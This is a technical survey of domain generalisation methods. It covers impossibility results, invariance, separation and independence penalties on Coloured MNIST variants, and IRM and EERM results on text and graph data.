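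Unlabelled test inputs alone cannot guarantee low test error. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) study three assumptions: that training and test inputs have similar distributions, that some available classifier has low error on both, and that p(y|x) does not change. They prove that without either one of the first two, success cannot be guaranteed, even if the other two hold.

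To see why the second assumption matters, suppose the inputs are whole numbers up to 1,000. Training uses the even numbers, which have label 1 above 500 and label 0 otherwise. Testing uses the odd numbers, which have the opposite labels. Each number has a single fixed label, so p(y|x) never changes. If the available classifiers only compare a number with a threshold, the two sets of inputs are also nearly indistinguishable to them, because any threshold splits the even and odd numbers in almost the same proportions. But a threshold that classifies all the even numbers correctly misclassifies almost all the odd ones.

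Ben David and colleagues also show that reweighting the training data to resemble the test inputs can greatly improve the result on one task and make it much worse on another, even though the learner cannot tell the tasks apart. The previous section's guarantee for importance weighting relied on smoothness, which rules out labels that alternate between neighbouring numbers.

More data can help, but the amount needed may be impractical. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that the total sample size needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the training and test distributions relate. In some of their settings, most of this sample can be unlabelled test inputs, and the number of labelled training examples needed stays at its usual level.

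### When z has the same distribution but the labels differ

Many methods train the encoder to make the distribution of z the same in training and at test. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct a case where this ruins an easy problem. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. Assigning label 1 to everything between −½ and 3/2 classifies every input correctly in both environments.

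Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to each training input and subtracts 1 from each test input. In both environments z is uniform between 0 and 1, so the alignment is perfect. But label 1 corresponds to the upper half of the interval in training and the lower half at test. At each z, any classifier on z is wrong in exactly one environment, so its two error rates add up to 1. With equal weights on training and test, the encoder raises the concept shift from zero to 0.693 nats.

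Alignment also fails when label frequencies differ between environments. Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between distributions by d, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, so d is at most 1. Their proof compares the true labels with the model's predictions in three steps.

1. Predictions are a function of z, so by the data processing inequality their distributions in the two environments are no further apart than those of z.
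2. Within an environment, the distance between the distributions of true and predicted labels is at most the square root of the error rate.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance d_y between the two label distributions is at most the distance d_z between the distributions of z plus the two square roots.

The square of the sum of two square roots is at most twice the sum of the error rates. If d_y is at least d_z, it follows that

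training error rate + test error rate ≥ ½(d_y − d_z)²

The pneumonia rate is 1.2% at NIH and 34.2% at Mount Sinai. If z has the same distribution at both hospitals, the bound implies that the two error rates add up to at least 8.2%. A direct count raises this minimum to 33%. The model must predict pneumonia equally often at both hospitals, so the gaps between its prediction rate and the two true rates add up to at least 33 percentage points, and each hospital's error rate is at least as large as its gap.

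The lower bound can also be zero when alignment fails completely. Zhao and colleagues point out that this happens in their own example, where half the labels are 1 in both environments. The colour-only encoder is similar, since colours and labels are both balanced in every environment.

In experiments on three sets of digit images (MNIST, USPS and SVHN), Zhao and colleagues trained a network to align its representations. Test accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, because digit frequencies differ across the three datasets. But the datasets also differ in image style, so the experiments do not establish that the difference in digit frequencies caused the decline.

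*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) responds to the lower bound by aligning z separately for each label, so the overall distribution of z can change with the label frequencies. Such a representation isn't invariant in the sense used here, but a researcher who knows the pneumonia rate at each hospital can correct for the change. Going from NIH to Mount Sinai multiplies the odds of pneumonia at every z by about 43, so a patient with a 10% risk at NIH would have an 83% risk at Mount Sinai.

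### Too few training environments

Even if an invariant feature exists, the training environments may not distinguish it from features that only look invariant. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calculates how many environments are needed to tell them apart in a simple model. The label is +1 or −1. Some features have a fixed Gaussian distribution given the label, while d_e others, called environmental features, have means and variances that depend on the environment. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) minimizes training risk over representations for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment.

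When the observed input is a linear function of the features and the encoder is linear, IRM ignores the environmental features if there are more than d_e training environments, except in degenerate cases. In the same setting, with d_e or fewer environments whose means are linearly independent, IRM can achieve a lower risk by using those features.

Two environmental features, each with variance 1, are enough to show the problem. Their means are 2 and 1 times the label in the first training environment, and 1 and 2 times the label in the second. The sum of the features divided by √2 has a mean of 2.12 times the label and a variance of 1 in both environments, so the label distribution given this combination is exactly the same in both. A classifier that uses this combination is right 98.3% of the time.

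Suppose the truly invariant feature has a mean equal to the label and a variance of 1. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 84.1% of the time, so the IRM objective does not favor it. If the environmental features have means of −2 and −1 times the label in the test environment, the accuracy of the combined environmental feature falls to 1.7%. A third training environment with means of 1 and 0 times the label would have shown that the combined feature is not invariant, because no weighted sum of the two features has the same mean in all three environments.

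Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. With d_e or fewer environments, some predictor satisfies IRM's constraint using environmental features alone, and it has a lower error rate than the best invariant predictor wherever those features are informative enough.

The number of environmental features in real X-rays is unknown, but it could easily exceed the handful of hospitals in a typical study. The linear guarantee in *Invariant Risk Minimization* needs even more environments, in proportion to the number of parameters in the encoder, although two often suffice in the paper's experiments. In the shape-and-colour example, colour is the only environmental feature, so the two training environments are just enough to expose it.

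### Encoders that are invariant only near the training data

A nonlinear encoder can behave differently in different parts of the input space, so adding environments doesn't rule out bad solutions in the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that keeps only the invariant features within large balls around the environmental features' training means. It keeps all features everywhere else, and there the classifier gives the environmental features the same weights as ordinary training would.

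In high dimensions, almost all training inputs fall inside the balls. With 1,000 environmental features of variance 1 and balls of radius 38.7, the theorem implies that the fraction outside is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The model therefore matches the ideal invariant predictor on practically every training example, so IRM's penalty is close to zero, and no realistic dataset would be enough to distinguish the two predictors.

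In a test environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every input falls outside the balls. The model then makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the error rate can exceed 97%.

The theorem proves that IRM permits this encoder, but it doesn't prove that training will find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the encoder will often achieve a better value of the objective, because it has a slightly lower risk on the rare training inputs outside the balls. Whether a real network learns something similar depends on its architecture and training. But both encoders are compatible with a near-zero measurement of I(y;e|z) on training data, so that measurement can't show which one the network has learned.

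### How diverse the training environments must be

According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, training environments that approximately cover all possible environments would solve the problem, but ordinary training would then work about as well as IRM. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) define coverage precisely. In their model, causal factors determine the label's distribution, while environmental factors affect the input and correlate with the label. They assume that the input identifies everything in the causal factors that matters for the label, and that every possible value of those factors occurs in at least one training environment.

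Under these assumptions, a model that is optimal in every training environment is optimal in all environments if any one of the following also holds:

- Its encoder responds only to the causal factors.
- The training environments together contain every combination of causal and environmental factors.
- The model stays optimal under every transformation of the inputs that preserves the causal information.

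Vuong and colleagues call the second condition sufficient and diverse training domains. It is hard to meet because 20 environmental factors with two values each have over a million combinations, and each combination must occur with every value of the causal factors. They conclude that with few training environments, nobody can verify that the conditions that guarantee success hold. A method that encourages these conditions may improve the odds of success, but it can also discard causal information that the model needs. Vuong and colleagues therefore recommend preserving as much of that information as possible.

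Full coverage would not be enough in the shape-and-colour example. All four combinations of shape and colour occur in both training environments, yet the models that use colour fail at test. The theorem doesn't apply, because concept shift prevents any single model from being optimal in every environment.

### Limiting the size of the change

A researcher who does not know which relations are stable can instead assume a limit on how much the whole distribution changes between training and testing. One such limit is D(P‖Q) ≤ r, where D is the KL divergence, P is the training distribution and Q is the test distribution. The distributions Q that satisfy it form a KL ball of radius r, and the aim is to bound the highest average loss over that ball.

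We can find the worst distribution with Lagrange multipliers. Let α enforce the condition that probabilities add up to 1, and let λ enforce the limit on the divergence. Setting the derivative for each outcome to zero gives

Q = λP / (α − loss)

so the outcomes with the highest losses gain the most probability. Substituting this into D(P‖Q) = r gives λ = e^(−r) exp(E_P[log(α − loss)]), and the average loss under Q is α − λ. The worst-case loss is therefore

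min over α of α − e^(−r) exp(E_P[log(α − loss)])

where α must be at least the largest possible loss. This dual formula replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number. Sutter and colleagues prove a more general version with extra terms for known facts about the test distribution.

The colour-only classifier has a loss of 1 on the 15% of training examples it gets wrong and 0 on the rest. With r = 1.550 nats, the minimum is at α = 1.02, where the formula gives 1.02 − 0.12 = 0.90. This equals the classifier's error rate in the test environment, which lies on the edge of this ball.

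Over the same ball, the shape-only classifier has a worst-case error rate of 94%, although its actual error rate stays at 25%. The ball also contains distributions where the relation between shape and label no longer holds, because the researcher has not ruled them out. The worst-case error rate depends only on r and the training error, and it rises with the training error. Minimising the worst-case error rate over a KL ball therefore selects the same classifier as ordinary training, which here is one that follows colour.

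The radius is also hard to choose. A ball around the pooled training data needs a radius of only 0.012 nats to include both training environments. The colour-only classifier's error rate is at most about 21% on any distribution in this ball, but the test environment is far outside it.

### Using partial knowledge of the test distribution

Sutter and colleagues handle the shift with known facts about the test population and use the KL ball only for sampling error. In their main example, a training sample for predicting heart disease contains too many elderly men, but the researcher knows that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. Among all distributions consistent with such facts, the method picks the one with the smallest D(Q‖P), called the information projection of P. In practice, the method reweights the training examples until their averages match the known facts.

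How well this works depends on which fact the researcher knows. In the shape-and-colour example, the researcher could learn from unlabelled test inputs that shape and colour match 30% of the time instead of 67.5%. Reweighting the training data to fit this number changes the mix of inputs but not the probability of each label given the input, so the best model using both features stays the same, as does its test error of 1.105 nats. But if the researcher knew that colour equals the label 10% of the time, the projection would reproduce the test distribution exactly.

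Sutter and colleagues prove that every test distribution that gives no probability to events impossible in training is the projection of the training distribution P for some suitable fact. In general, that fact is the average log ratio of the two distributions, which a researcher would rarely know. Their other justification is that if a large sample from P happened to match the known averages, a typical example in it would follow the projection, but a real change of population need not resemble such a coincidence.

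With N training examples and a finite number k of possible outcomes, the probability that the chosen model's risk under the projection exceeds the worst case in the ball is at most

(N + 1)^k e^(−rN)

The shape-and-colour example has eight outcomes, so with 1,000 examples and r = 0.06 this probability is below 1%. The radius can shrink as N grows. Among methods with the same exponential guarantee, this one gives the lowest upper limit on the risk as N goes to infinity. But the guarantee applies to the projection, so it does not cover the real test distribution if the known facts leave out an important change.

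Sutter and colleagues tested the method on a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients, training on 20 drawn from the oldest fifth of the men. They also gave the method the average of every feature and of the label in the full dataset, to within 0.001. For some values of r, its error rate was comparable to that of a logistic regression trained on all 303 patients. But few hospitals would know these averages, including the disease rate, so precisely for a new population.

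## Controlled experiments: three versions of Coloured MNIST

Researchers can calculate the information loss and the latent error exactly in Coloured MNIST, because its designers chose every probability. Federici and colleagues used this dataset and two variants to compare four criteria for training an encoder, and found that none works on all three versions.

### Three datasets with known probabilities

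MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. In Coloured MNIST, an image's label y and environment e are related only to its digit and colour, not to handwriting style or position. If the image x always reveals its digit and colour, this pair therefore holds all the information that x contains about y and e. The pair has only 20 possible values, from ten digits and two colours, and replacing x with it doesn't change any information quantity that involves x, y and e. We can then sum over a short table of probabilities instead of estimating a distribution over 1,568 pixel values.

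The original version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, labels digits 0–4 as 0 and digits 5–9 as 1, then flips a quarter of the labels at random. The colour matches the final label with a probability that depends on the environment. This is the shape-and-colour example with pictures, where "shape" means whether the digit is 5 or more. *GRIT* (2025) uses the same probabilities.

In the d-CMNIST variant, the environment also changes how often each digit occurs, and in the y-CMNIST variant, it also changes how often each label occurs.

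| Environment | Share of training data, original | Share of training data, variants | Colour agrees with label | Digits 5–9 in d-CMNIST | Label 1 in y-CMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second training environment | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Test environment | none | none | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the original Coloured MNIST, a digit from 5–9 and label 1 each have probability 0.5 in every environment. In d-CMNIST, the label is still generated from the digit, so p(y|d) is the same in every environment but p(d|y) varies. In y-CMNIST, the digit is generated from the label, so p(d|y) is the same in every environment but p(y|d) varies. For example, a digit from 5–9 has label 1 with probability 67% in the first training environment of y-CMNIST and 92% in the second.

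All three datasets have the same test environment and, in the pooled training data, the same joint distribution of digit and label, so digits and labels cannot distinguish the datasets without environment labels. On each dataset, a digit-only encoder therefore has the same test error as the shape-only encoder, 0.286 nats, and a model that ignores the image has a test error of 0.417 nats.

### Four training criteria

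Each criterion adds a penalty to the training loss:

training cross-entropy + λ × penalty

The penalty is one of four quantities, measured on the training data:

- Compression penalises I(x;z), the total information in the representation. It makes no use of the environment.
- Independence penalises I(z;e), so that z has the same distribution in every environment.
- Invariance penalises I(y;e|z), so that a given z implies the same label probabilities in every environment.
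- Separation penalises I(z;e|y), so that images with the same label have the same distribution of z in every environment.

The last three are linked by the identity that earlier gave a lower limit on I(z;e):

I(z;e|y) + I(y;e) = I(y;e|z) + I(z;e)

In the original dataset, label frequencies are the same across environments, so I(y;e) = 0 and separation is equivalent to independence and invariance together. In the two variants, I(y;e) is positive (0.015 nats in d-CMNIST and 0.063 nats in y-CMNIST), so independence and invariance cannot both hold.

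Proposition 4, the guarantee for invariance, does not cover test data chosen partly by label. Proposition 5 of Federici and colleagues gives separation a guarantee that does:

I(y;t|z) ≤ I(y;t) + I(z;e|y)

The proof starts with the chain rule, which gives I(y;t|z) ≤ I(yz;t) = I(y;t) + I(z;t|y). Given the environment e and the label y, t depends only on chance and contains no further information about z, so I(z;t|y) ≤ I(z;e|y). Perfect separation makes I(z;e|y) zero, so the latent concept shift is at most I(y;t), which measures the change in label frequencies between training and test.

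Anyone who knows the test label frequencies can correct for that change. With p(z|y) fixed, Bayes' rule gives

p_test(y|z) = p_train(y|z) × [p_test(y)/p_train(y)] / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Between the two training environments of y-CMNIST, the odds of label 1 rise from 2/3 to 4, a factor of six. For a digit from 5–9 they therefore rise from 2 to 12, which is the change from 67% to 92%.

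Federici and colleagues state that, at each z, the corrected classifier has the same error as the original classifier had in training. This is true if the original classifier is exact, but otherwise the correction can increase the error. Suppose the true probability is 10% in training and the classifier gives 20%, an error of 0.037 nats. If the odds then rise ninefold, the true probability becomes 50%, the corrected prediction is 69%, and the error is 0.080 nats.

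### What each criterion keeps

Federici and colleagues first optimised the criteria directly, without pictures or neural networks. Their encoder was a table that assigned each of the 20 combinations a probability distribution over 64 values of z. Because there are more values than inputs, the table can represent any encoder that matters here, including noisy ones. They calculated the penalties exactly and trained a new table for each value of λ, from 0 to a million. For compression they stopped at 10, since λ = 2 was usually enough to erase the representation.

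Most of the results follow from a few numbers. These are the penalties, in nats, for an encoder that keeps only the digit or only the colour:

| Dataset | Encoder keeps | Independence, I(z;e) | Invariance, I(y;e\|z) | Separation, I(z;e\|y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | Colour | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| d-CMNIST | Digit | 0.063 | 0 | 0.048 |
| d-CMNIST | Colour | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
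| y-CMNIST | Digit | 0.015 | 0.048 | 0 |
| y-CMNIST | Colour | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.007 |

(Federici and colleagues print 0.000636 for the independence of colour in d-CMNIST. That value violates the identity, and recalculating it gives 0.00636.)

On the original dataset, invariance and separation both work. Their penalties are zero for the digit and positive for colour, so a large enough λ removes colour from the representation. For invariance, λ must exceed about 24, because going from both features to the digit alone raises the training cross-entropy by 0.208 nats and lowers the penalty by only 0.0085.

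Requiring the representation to be independent of the environment raises the test error from 1.105 nats to 1.447. Digit and colour point to the same label in 70% of images in the first training environment and 65% in the second, so a representation that keeps both contains information about the environment. A representation that keeps only one contains none, and colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. The most informative encoder that satisfies independence therefore keeps the colour and drops the digit.

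Compression also removes information about the digit before information about the colour, because it keeps whatever best predicts the training labels. At full strength, it makes the representation constant, and the error is 0.417.

Only invariance works on d-CMNIST. *Invariant Risk Minimization* had predicted that methods based on p(z|y) would fail if digit frequencies changed between environments, and Federici and colleagues confirmed this. The separation penalty is six times larger for the digit than for the colour, so it pushes the encoder towards colour.

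We can calculate which encoder a very strong separation penalty leads to. Separation imposes one linear condition for each label, and a noisy encoder can meet both. The most informative encoder that does so has two values of z. It outputs 1 always when digit and colour both indicate label 1, never when only the digit does, 56% of the time when only the colour does, and 25% of the time when neither does. This encoder satisfies separation exactly in the two training environments, where z matches the label 76% of the time, but in the test environment z matches the label only 26% of the time. This doesn't violate Proposition 5, because I(z;e|y) is positive once we include the test environment, but two training environments are too few to reveal that dependence.

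On y-CMNIST the roles of separation and invariance are reversed, and separation is the criterion that leads to the digit. No encoder can satisfy invariance, because the two training environments differ too much. For every combination of digit and colour, the joint probability of that combination and label 1 is at least 1.78 times as high in the second environment as in the first, while its joint probability with label 0 is at most 0.67 times as high. The odds of label 1 given z are therefore at least 2.67 times as high in the second environment, whichever combinations an encoder merges into one value of z. The invariance penalty is also smallest for the wrong encoder. It is 0.037 nats with both features, 0.044 with colour alone, 0.048 with the digit alone and 0.063 with neither.

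So the choice between invariance and separation depends on whether the environment affects the label through the features we want to keep, or affects the label directly, which then affects those features. Pneumonia detection looks more like y-CMNIST, since the disease causes the shadow on the X-ray and hospitals differ in how common the disease is. But Mount Sinai also labelled more loosely, and neither variant includes differences in labelling.

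Neither criterion is appropriate for some data. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes a version of Coloured MNIST where colour directly affects the label, by an amount that changes with the environment. The relationship between colour and label is then unstable, but an encoder that removes colour loses information that a good predictor needs.

### Neural networks trained on the pictures

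Federici and colleagues then trained networks on the pictures themselves, with five methods that approximate these criteria:

- The Variational Information Bottleneck (VIB) approximates compression by adding noise to z and penalising an upper bound on I(x;z).
- The Domain Adversarial Neural Network (DANN) approximates independence. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the environment from z, and the encoder learns to make it fail.
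- The conditional version, CDANN, also gives the discriminator the true label and so approximates separation.
- Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) approximates invariance.
- Variance-based Risk Extrapolation (VREx) penalises the variance of the risk across environments.

All five used the same classifier and the same encoder, which outputs 64 numbers. Each run began with 3,000 updates without the penalty, and λ then rose steadily until update 25,000. Federici and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds and found consistent results with a convolutional encoder. On the original dataset, most of the networks came close to the curve of training and test loss obtained by directly optimising their criterion. VIB was an exception, because the network's architecture influences whether VIB discards colour, digit or handwriting style first.

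On the variants, the approximations often failed even where the criterion itself was right. IRM ended far from the best achievable result on both.

With cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers, as *Against All Likelihood* (2026) notes, the ideal form of IRM reduces to a statement of conditional independence, the invariance condition used here. Checking whether any other classifier on z would do better in some environment is impractical, so the version people use, IRMv1, checks only one kind of change. If f(x) is the model's output before conversion to a probability, the penalty for environment e is

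[d/dw risk_e(w × f)]² at w = 1

This is zero if making all predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the risk in that environment. A model can meet this condition by being overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Labels are −1 and 1, and the loss is half the squared error. With unlimited data and the strongest possible penalty, IRMv1 does not select the digit-only predictor.

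| Method | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss when colour agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, strongest penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The IRMv1 solution relies on colour more than ordinary training does, and its reliance grows as λ increases, so IRMv1 can be worse than using no penalty. Adding any number of environments where colour agrees with the label more than 72% of the time would not change the solution.

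Federici and colleagues offer two explanations for IRM's results on d-CMNIST. One is this relaxation, and the other is that the gradient of the penalty quickly shrinks to almost nothing, so the encoder stops changing. The IRMv1 penalty is zero for the digit-only classifier on all three datasets, because the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time whichever label is more common. Training did not find this classifier on y-CMNIST, even though it predicts well and has no penalty, so the lack of an invariant encoder there does not explain the result.

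The same symmetry helps VREx. The digit-only classifier has a risk of 0.562 nats in every environment of every version, so the variance of its risk across environments is zero, even on y-CMNIST. VREx did better than VIB on both variants. It would probably not benefit in this way from a feature with different error rates for the two labels, because the risk of a classifier using that feature would vary with the label frequencies.

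CDANN had trouble on y-CMNIST, although it approximates the one criterion that works there. The discriminator's loss gives a lower bound on the information z contains about the environment, but this bound is tight only when the discriminator is nearly optimal. The encoder can therefore lower the penalty by exploiting a weak discriminator, without removing the information from z. Federici and colleagues updated the discriminator 64 times for every encoder update. More discriminator updates improved stability and performance, but training time grows in proportion.

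IRM's early success also depended partly on how its settings were chosen. In the original experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network that saw only greyscale images. The experimenters selected the IRM settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues instead drew settings at random, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training on the original problem, but the run with the best training objective value had a notably higher test loss than a model that always predicts zero.

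Sampling noise is another difficulty. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which exact IRMv1 finds the digit-only predictor, and changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. The exact solution became the predictor that always outputs zero. A moderate λ is less fragile, but there is no established way to choose it from training data. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on a version with two colours per label and found no improvement over ordinary training, while a greyscale model solved the task.

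### How much the training environments reveal

For the colour-only encoder on the original dataset, I(y;e|z) is only 0.010 nats across the training environments, while the latent concept shift between training and test is 0.283 nats. The training signal is still easy to detect with enough data. A standard test statistic is twice the number of examples times the measured information, which here exceeds 6 by chance about 5% of the time. It would be near 1,000 with 50,000 images, but would average only about 7 with a batch of 256, compared with 2 from chance alone. This may be why IRM and VREx, which compute their penalties from one batch at a time, were unstable with small batches. Federici and colleagues used 4,096 images per batch for these two methods and 256 for the others.

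More images make the estimate of 0.010 more precise, but they don't help it predict 0.283. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time at test, the training data would be the same and the latent concept shift would be zero.

With a single training environment, every penalty that involves e is zero for every encoder, so the penalties provide no signal. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) tests this case with colour wrong for 5% of training images and 95% of test images. IRM, VREx, DANN and CDANN all had a test accuracy of about 5%, the same as ordinary training. The paper's proposed method reached 69.1% with settings chosen on test data and 21.4% with settings chosen on training data.

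Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, varied how much the environments differed in text classification. In the set-up closest to Coloured MNIST, they inserted tokens that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test. With two classes, I(y;e|token) is then 0.032 nats, about three times the value for colour. On book reviews, test accuracy rose from 11.7% with ordinary training to 67.2% with IRM, and on film descriptions it rose from 14.7% to 72.8%.

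The experiments also used misleading cues created by a hidden common cause and by biased selection of examples. IRM had the higher test accuracy in all nine combinations of cue and dataset, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. IRM had no advantage when the environments were identical, and its test accuracy tended to rise as they became more different.

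These results are much better than IRM's on the variants of Coloured MNIST, partly because of the experimental design. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, so the encoder could not adapt to the training environments. They also balanced the classes. One of their tasks resembles y-CMNIST in that the label (a film's genre) influences the text, but the genre frequencies are the same in every environment. In y-CMNIST, the label frequencies changed between environments, which made invariance impossible.

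Two of their experiments used less artificial cues. One used biographies in which gender predicted profession 99% and 80% of the time in training, and the association reversed at test. IRM raised mean accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. The other used film reviews with actors' names as the misleading cue. A moderate penalty raised test accuracy only slightly, from 73.9% to 74.5%, and a penalty ten times stronger lowered it to 70.4%, even though the classifier became much less sensitive to the names.

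### Does I(y;e|prediction) track accuracy in new environments?

If I(y;e|z) is a good measure of how far a representation is from being invariant, models with lower values should perform better when the environment changes. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this on Coloured MNIST in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*. They mainly propose a different measure, based on how much the classifier's weights would change if one environment counted slightly more in training. An appendix compares it with I(y;e|prediction), which replaces z with the model's predicted label.

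Networks were trained with IRM and VREx on two or five environments, using four penalty strengths from 0 to 1,000 and 50 networks for each. I(y;e|prediction) was calculated exactly for every network, and its correlation with accuracy in the worst possible environment was −0.992 for VREx and −0.986 for IRM.

These numbers are striking, but the networks differed mainly in how far they relied on colour. The penalty strength controls this reliance, and both quantities depend on it. We can get a similar pattern without training anything, using a model that follows the colour in some fraction of cases and the digit in the rest. Colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. As the fraction goes from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, I(y;e|prediction) rises from 0 to 0.036 nats and worst-case accuracy falls from 75% to 0. Across the five models, the two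 measures have a correlation of −0.83 and give exactly opposite rankings.

The correlation therefore shows that I(y;e|prediction) is a good gauge of how much a model uses the only unstable feature when that feature already varies in training. It doesn't show that the measure would rank models that differ in other ways. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) points out that random predictions also satisfy an invariance condition of this kind. With balanced labels, they have zero I(y;e|prediction) and 50% accuracy, so they would tie on this measure with a digit-only model that scores 75%. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only models that already have good accuracy on data like the training data. They also assume that whatever is stable across the training environments is stable everywhere.

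The exact calculation was possible only because label, prediction and environment each take a few values. When Ye and colleagues replaced it with the output of a statistical test for conditional independence, the correlations fell to −0.077 for VREx and −0.119 for IRM. Such a test measures the strength of the evidence for a dependence more than the size of the dependence, so a better estimator might preserve more of the correlation. No replication of either the strong correlations or their drop seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

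## Trained models on real data: graphs, image benchmarks and multimodal language models

Researchers can calculate the information loss and latent error exactly for Coloured MNIST, but not for photographs or citation networks. Most train a model with a method the theory suggests and compare its test accuracy with that of ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the pooled training data. A few estimate information quantities from samples.

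### EERM on six graph datasets

Wu and colleagues tested EERM on six datasets. EERM edits a training graph to create artificial environments and penalises the variance of the risk across them. For two of the datasets, they created the shift themselves. One randomly initialised network generated each node's label from its real features, and another generated misleading features from the label and the environment. EERM was consistently more accurate than ordinary training on the test graphs. When they removed the misleading features at prediction time, training accuracy fell much more for the ordinary model than for EERM, which is direct evidence that EERM relied less on those features.

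The other four datasets have natural shifts. In one, models assign each arXiv paper to one of 40 subject areas. The training papers date from before 2011, and the test papers from three later periods. Wu and colleagues used two graph networks, GraphSAGE and GPRGNN.

| Network and method | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, ordinary training | 42.1% | 39.9% | 36.7% |
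| GraphSAGE, EERM | 41.6% | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 47.3% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| GPRGNN, EERM | 49.9% | 48.6% | 44.9% |

EERM had higher accuracy in five of the six comparisons. The largest gain was from 41.5% to 44.9%, a relative increase given as 8.1% in the paper. With GPRGNN, most of the advantage was present in the earliest period, and accuracy then fell almost as much with EERM (5.0 points) as without it (5.7). With GraphSAGE, accuracy started slightly lower with EERM but fell only half as much as without it.

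The results on Facebook networks are much weaker, and neither method learned much that carried over to new colleges. The task has two classes, and the models trained on three colleges and made predictions for three others. EERM was ahead in eight of nine comparisons, but both methods' accuracies were all between 50.2% and 56.7%. The largest gain was from 50.2% to 53.8%, with standard deviations of 5.8 and 4.9 points. If the classes are equally common and the errors symmetric, a prediction that is right 56.7% of the time contains 0.009 nats of information about the label, out of a possible 0.693.

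In detecting illicit transactions on a Bitcoin network, EERM improved the F1 score by about 10% on average over ordinary training. F1 combines the share of illicit transactions that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Both methods did worse after a dark market shut down during the test period, but ordinary training declined more. Wu and colleagues describe the shutdown as unpredictable from the training data, so no penalty computed on those data could have prepared a model for it. Part of the drop may also come from F1's dependence on how common illicit transactions are. A detector that finds 80% of illicit transactions and wrongly flags 2% of the others has an F1 of 0.81 if 10% of transactions are illicit, but 0.42 if only 1% are.

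### Why message passing defeats IRM and VREx

Graph networks build a node's representation by repeatedly mixing its features with those of its neighbours, which is called message passing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, argue that this step undermines both IRM and VREx, the variance penalty on which EERM is built. Their model of the data is

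y = Aᵏx₁ + n₁ and x₂ = Aᵐy + n₂ + ε

where A mixes each node's value with its neighbours' values, n₁ and n₂ are noise, and ε depends on the environment. The label therefore depends on the stable feature x₁ up to k steps away, and the misleading feature x₂ depends on the labels up to m steps away. Without A, this is the one-node example from the section on invariance, and Wang and colleagues prove that IRMv1 and VREx can then learn to use x₁ alone.

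Now suppose a network ignores x₂ and mixes x₁ over s steps. For the IRMv1 penalty to be zero, its weight on the result must be either zero, which makes the model useless, or

θ = ⟨Aˢx₁, Aᵏx₁⟩ / ⟨Aˢx₁, Aˢx₁⟩

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two lists of node values entry by entry and adds up the products. If s = k, θ is 1 in every environment. Otherwise θ depends on the graph, so no single weight works everywhere.

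For example, suppose the label is the average of x₁ over a node and its neighbours, and the values of x₁ are independent with equal variance. If a model uses only the node's own x₁, the best weight is 1/2 when each node has one neighbour and 1/5 when each has four. The model uses the right feature, but its representation is not invariant, because the expected label for a given x₁ differs between sparse and dense graphs.

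A network with adjustable mixing could learn the right depth, but the IRMv1 and VREx objectives have several solutions for such a network, including some that use x₂ (Theorem 2.3 of the paper). The theorem does not establish how often training reaches these solutions.

The proposed remedy, Cross-environment Intra-class Alignment (CIA), penalises the distance between representations of nodes with the same label from different environments. This is separation, in the terms used for Coloured MNIST. Wang and colleagues prove that CIA leads to the invariant solution in their model if the stable pattern for each class is the same in every environment. That condition fails in d-CMNIST, where separation favoured colour.

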